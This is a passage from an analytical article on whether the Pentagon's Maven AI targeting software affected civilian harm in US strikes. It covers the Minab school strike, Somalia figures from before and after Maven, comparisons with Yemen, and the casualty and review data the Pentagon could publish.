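The loss of the database affects what anyone can learn after a strike. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the Inspector General's report came out in May, Admiral Cooper said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The article points out that the cancelled database could have helped. By August the Pentagon was considering partially restoring the programme, according to WJCT's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*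 (2026).

### Central Command's changes since Minab

In September Bloomberg reported that Central Command had tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike. The Yeshiva World, relaying the report, adds that the command now uses more public information about civilian activity around targets. Maven can also now recheck the intelligence behind a target. Pentagon officials say Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

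The changes address the right weaknesses. Reviewers would also have time for a screen of this kind on a busy day. In the earlier example of a checker that flags 59 sites in 1,000, spending an hour on each flag would take 59 of the 240 reviewer hours. Reviewers could use the rest on targets with old evidence, including some that the software had cleared.

No results have appeared, and some defence officials and outside experts still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly errors. It is also not publicly known whether an overdue refresh now blocks a strike or only produces another warning that a commander can bypass.

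Central Command could test the new checks without waiting for another war by running them on the target list as it stood on 27 February, using only the images and public information available then. A separate team could establish what each flagged site was. The command should count the schools and clinics that the checks find, excluding the Minab school, and search independently for ones they miss. The Minab school would be a poor test case because the developers revised the software with that error in mind.

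### What the Somalia figures can show

Shabibi's comparison of the two years on either side of December 2017 in Somalia is the longest record of civilian harm before and after Maven arrived. The deaths per strike in this table are calculated from the counts reported in Bot Mutiny.

| | Before Maven | After Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
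| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

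The higher share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would still occur more than a quarter of the time.

Looser rules explain the number of strikes better than Maven does, at least at first. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike (The Intercept, 2020). Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* reports that Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in the rest of that year, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018. The rate was about 3.8 strikes a month before Maven arrived and 3.9 a month in the year after.

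The pace of strikes did rise later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019) reports that Africa Command had already counted 28 strikes for 2019 when it answered Amnesty early that year. By then the crews had used Maven for more than a year, so it may have helped them find more targets. The rule change came two years earlier and cannot explain the rise by itself, but new commanders, more aircraft or events on the ground could.

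The new rules could also have raised the toll per strike, because crews no longer needed the same certainty that civilians were absent. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Airwars' "before" period includes about eight months under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even less clear. Comparing April to November 2017 with the same months of 2018 would be cleaner, because the rules were alike and only the later crews had Maven, but it would cover very few strikes.

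Even the death counts are uncertain. The minimum figures for the four years add up to 104, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, gives a range of 91 to 167 deaths for the whole campaign since 2007. That page counts only incidents with fair evidence or US confirmation, so the November analysis seems to include weaker reports, or incidents that Airwars has since reassessed. The United States has confirmed only five deaths. Africa Command says the militant group al-Shabaab coerces residents into making false claims, while experts told The Intercept in 2020 that relaxed standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as fighters.

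Measuring civilian deaths per strike hides the harm AI could do by increasing the number of strikes. If Maven helps the military find and strike twice as many targets, with the same care each time, deaths per strike stay the same but twice as many civilians die. Whether Maven increased the harm in Somalia is unknown, because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted.

The technology was also different then. Early Maven models detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites. Somalia may have been easier for them, since the first models were trained on drone footage from there. Results from that software, good or bad, are weak evidence about the 2026 system.

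### The evidence that AI reduces harm

A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The best support for such claims is still Lewis and Ilachinski's work on past incidents. That work and Albergotti's point about comparing images at Minab both show that software could have caught particular errors, but neither measures a reduction in deaths, and no army has published such a measurement.

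Airwars documented at least 224 civilian deaths in more than 1,000 strikes in Yemen in 2025, or about 0.2 per strike, well below the rate in Somalia. This comparison is weak evidence of whether checking kept up with the strikes, because the targets and weapons differed, researchers may have counted strikes differently, and it is unknown how far each campaign relied on AI.

A few mistakes can greatly change averages like these. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives the official total for 2025. According to Airwars, 148 of those deaths came from two attacks in Yemen, on a port and a detention centre. Without those attacks, the total would have been five, with the same software and staff. The strike on the school in Minab will have a similar effect on the figures for 2026. The share of strikes that hit a protected site is therefore a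 better measure of checking than the number of deaths.

### Figures the Pentagon would have to publish

The Pentagon could release most of the necessary figures as totals, months after the event, without naming a target or a source.

| Figure | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|
| Targets approved each day, and reviewers on duty | How many minutes each target received |
| Age of the newest image behind each fixed target | Whether rechecking kept pace with the list |
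| Targets that Maven proposed, ranked or only displayed | Which strikes to compare with which |
| Protected sites found on target lists before a strike, and who or what found them | Which checks work |
| Warnings raised, and warnings that commanders bypassed | Whether speed overrides the checks |
| Strikes on protected sites, with the approval rules then in force | Whether harm changed because of software or policy |

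Researchers would need about 610 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the share of harmful strikes from 14 to 20 per cent. That is far more than Somalia provided, but the Iran campaign was big enough. Strikes on schools and hospitals are presumably much rarer, and telling a rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 would take about 23,500 strikes in each group. The whole Iran campaign had little more than half the number needed for one group.

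Protected sites removed from a target list in time should be more common than protected sites hit by missiles, so counting the removals would show sooner whether checking is keeping up with the strikes. A high count could mean good checking or bad records, so the Pentagon would have to publish it with the results of an independent audit of the same list.

Congress already requires a yearly report on civilian casualties, and Airwars notes that the United States is one of the few countries whose military publishes such figures. The report for 2025 left out declared strikes in Nigeria and Syria. The report for 2026 will have to cover Iran, and Congress could require it to include these figures.
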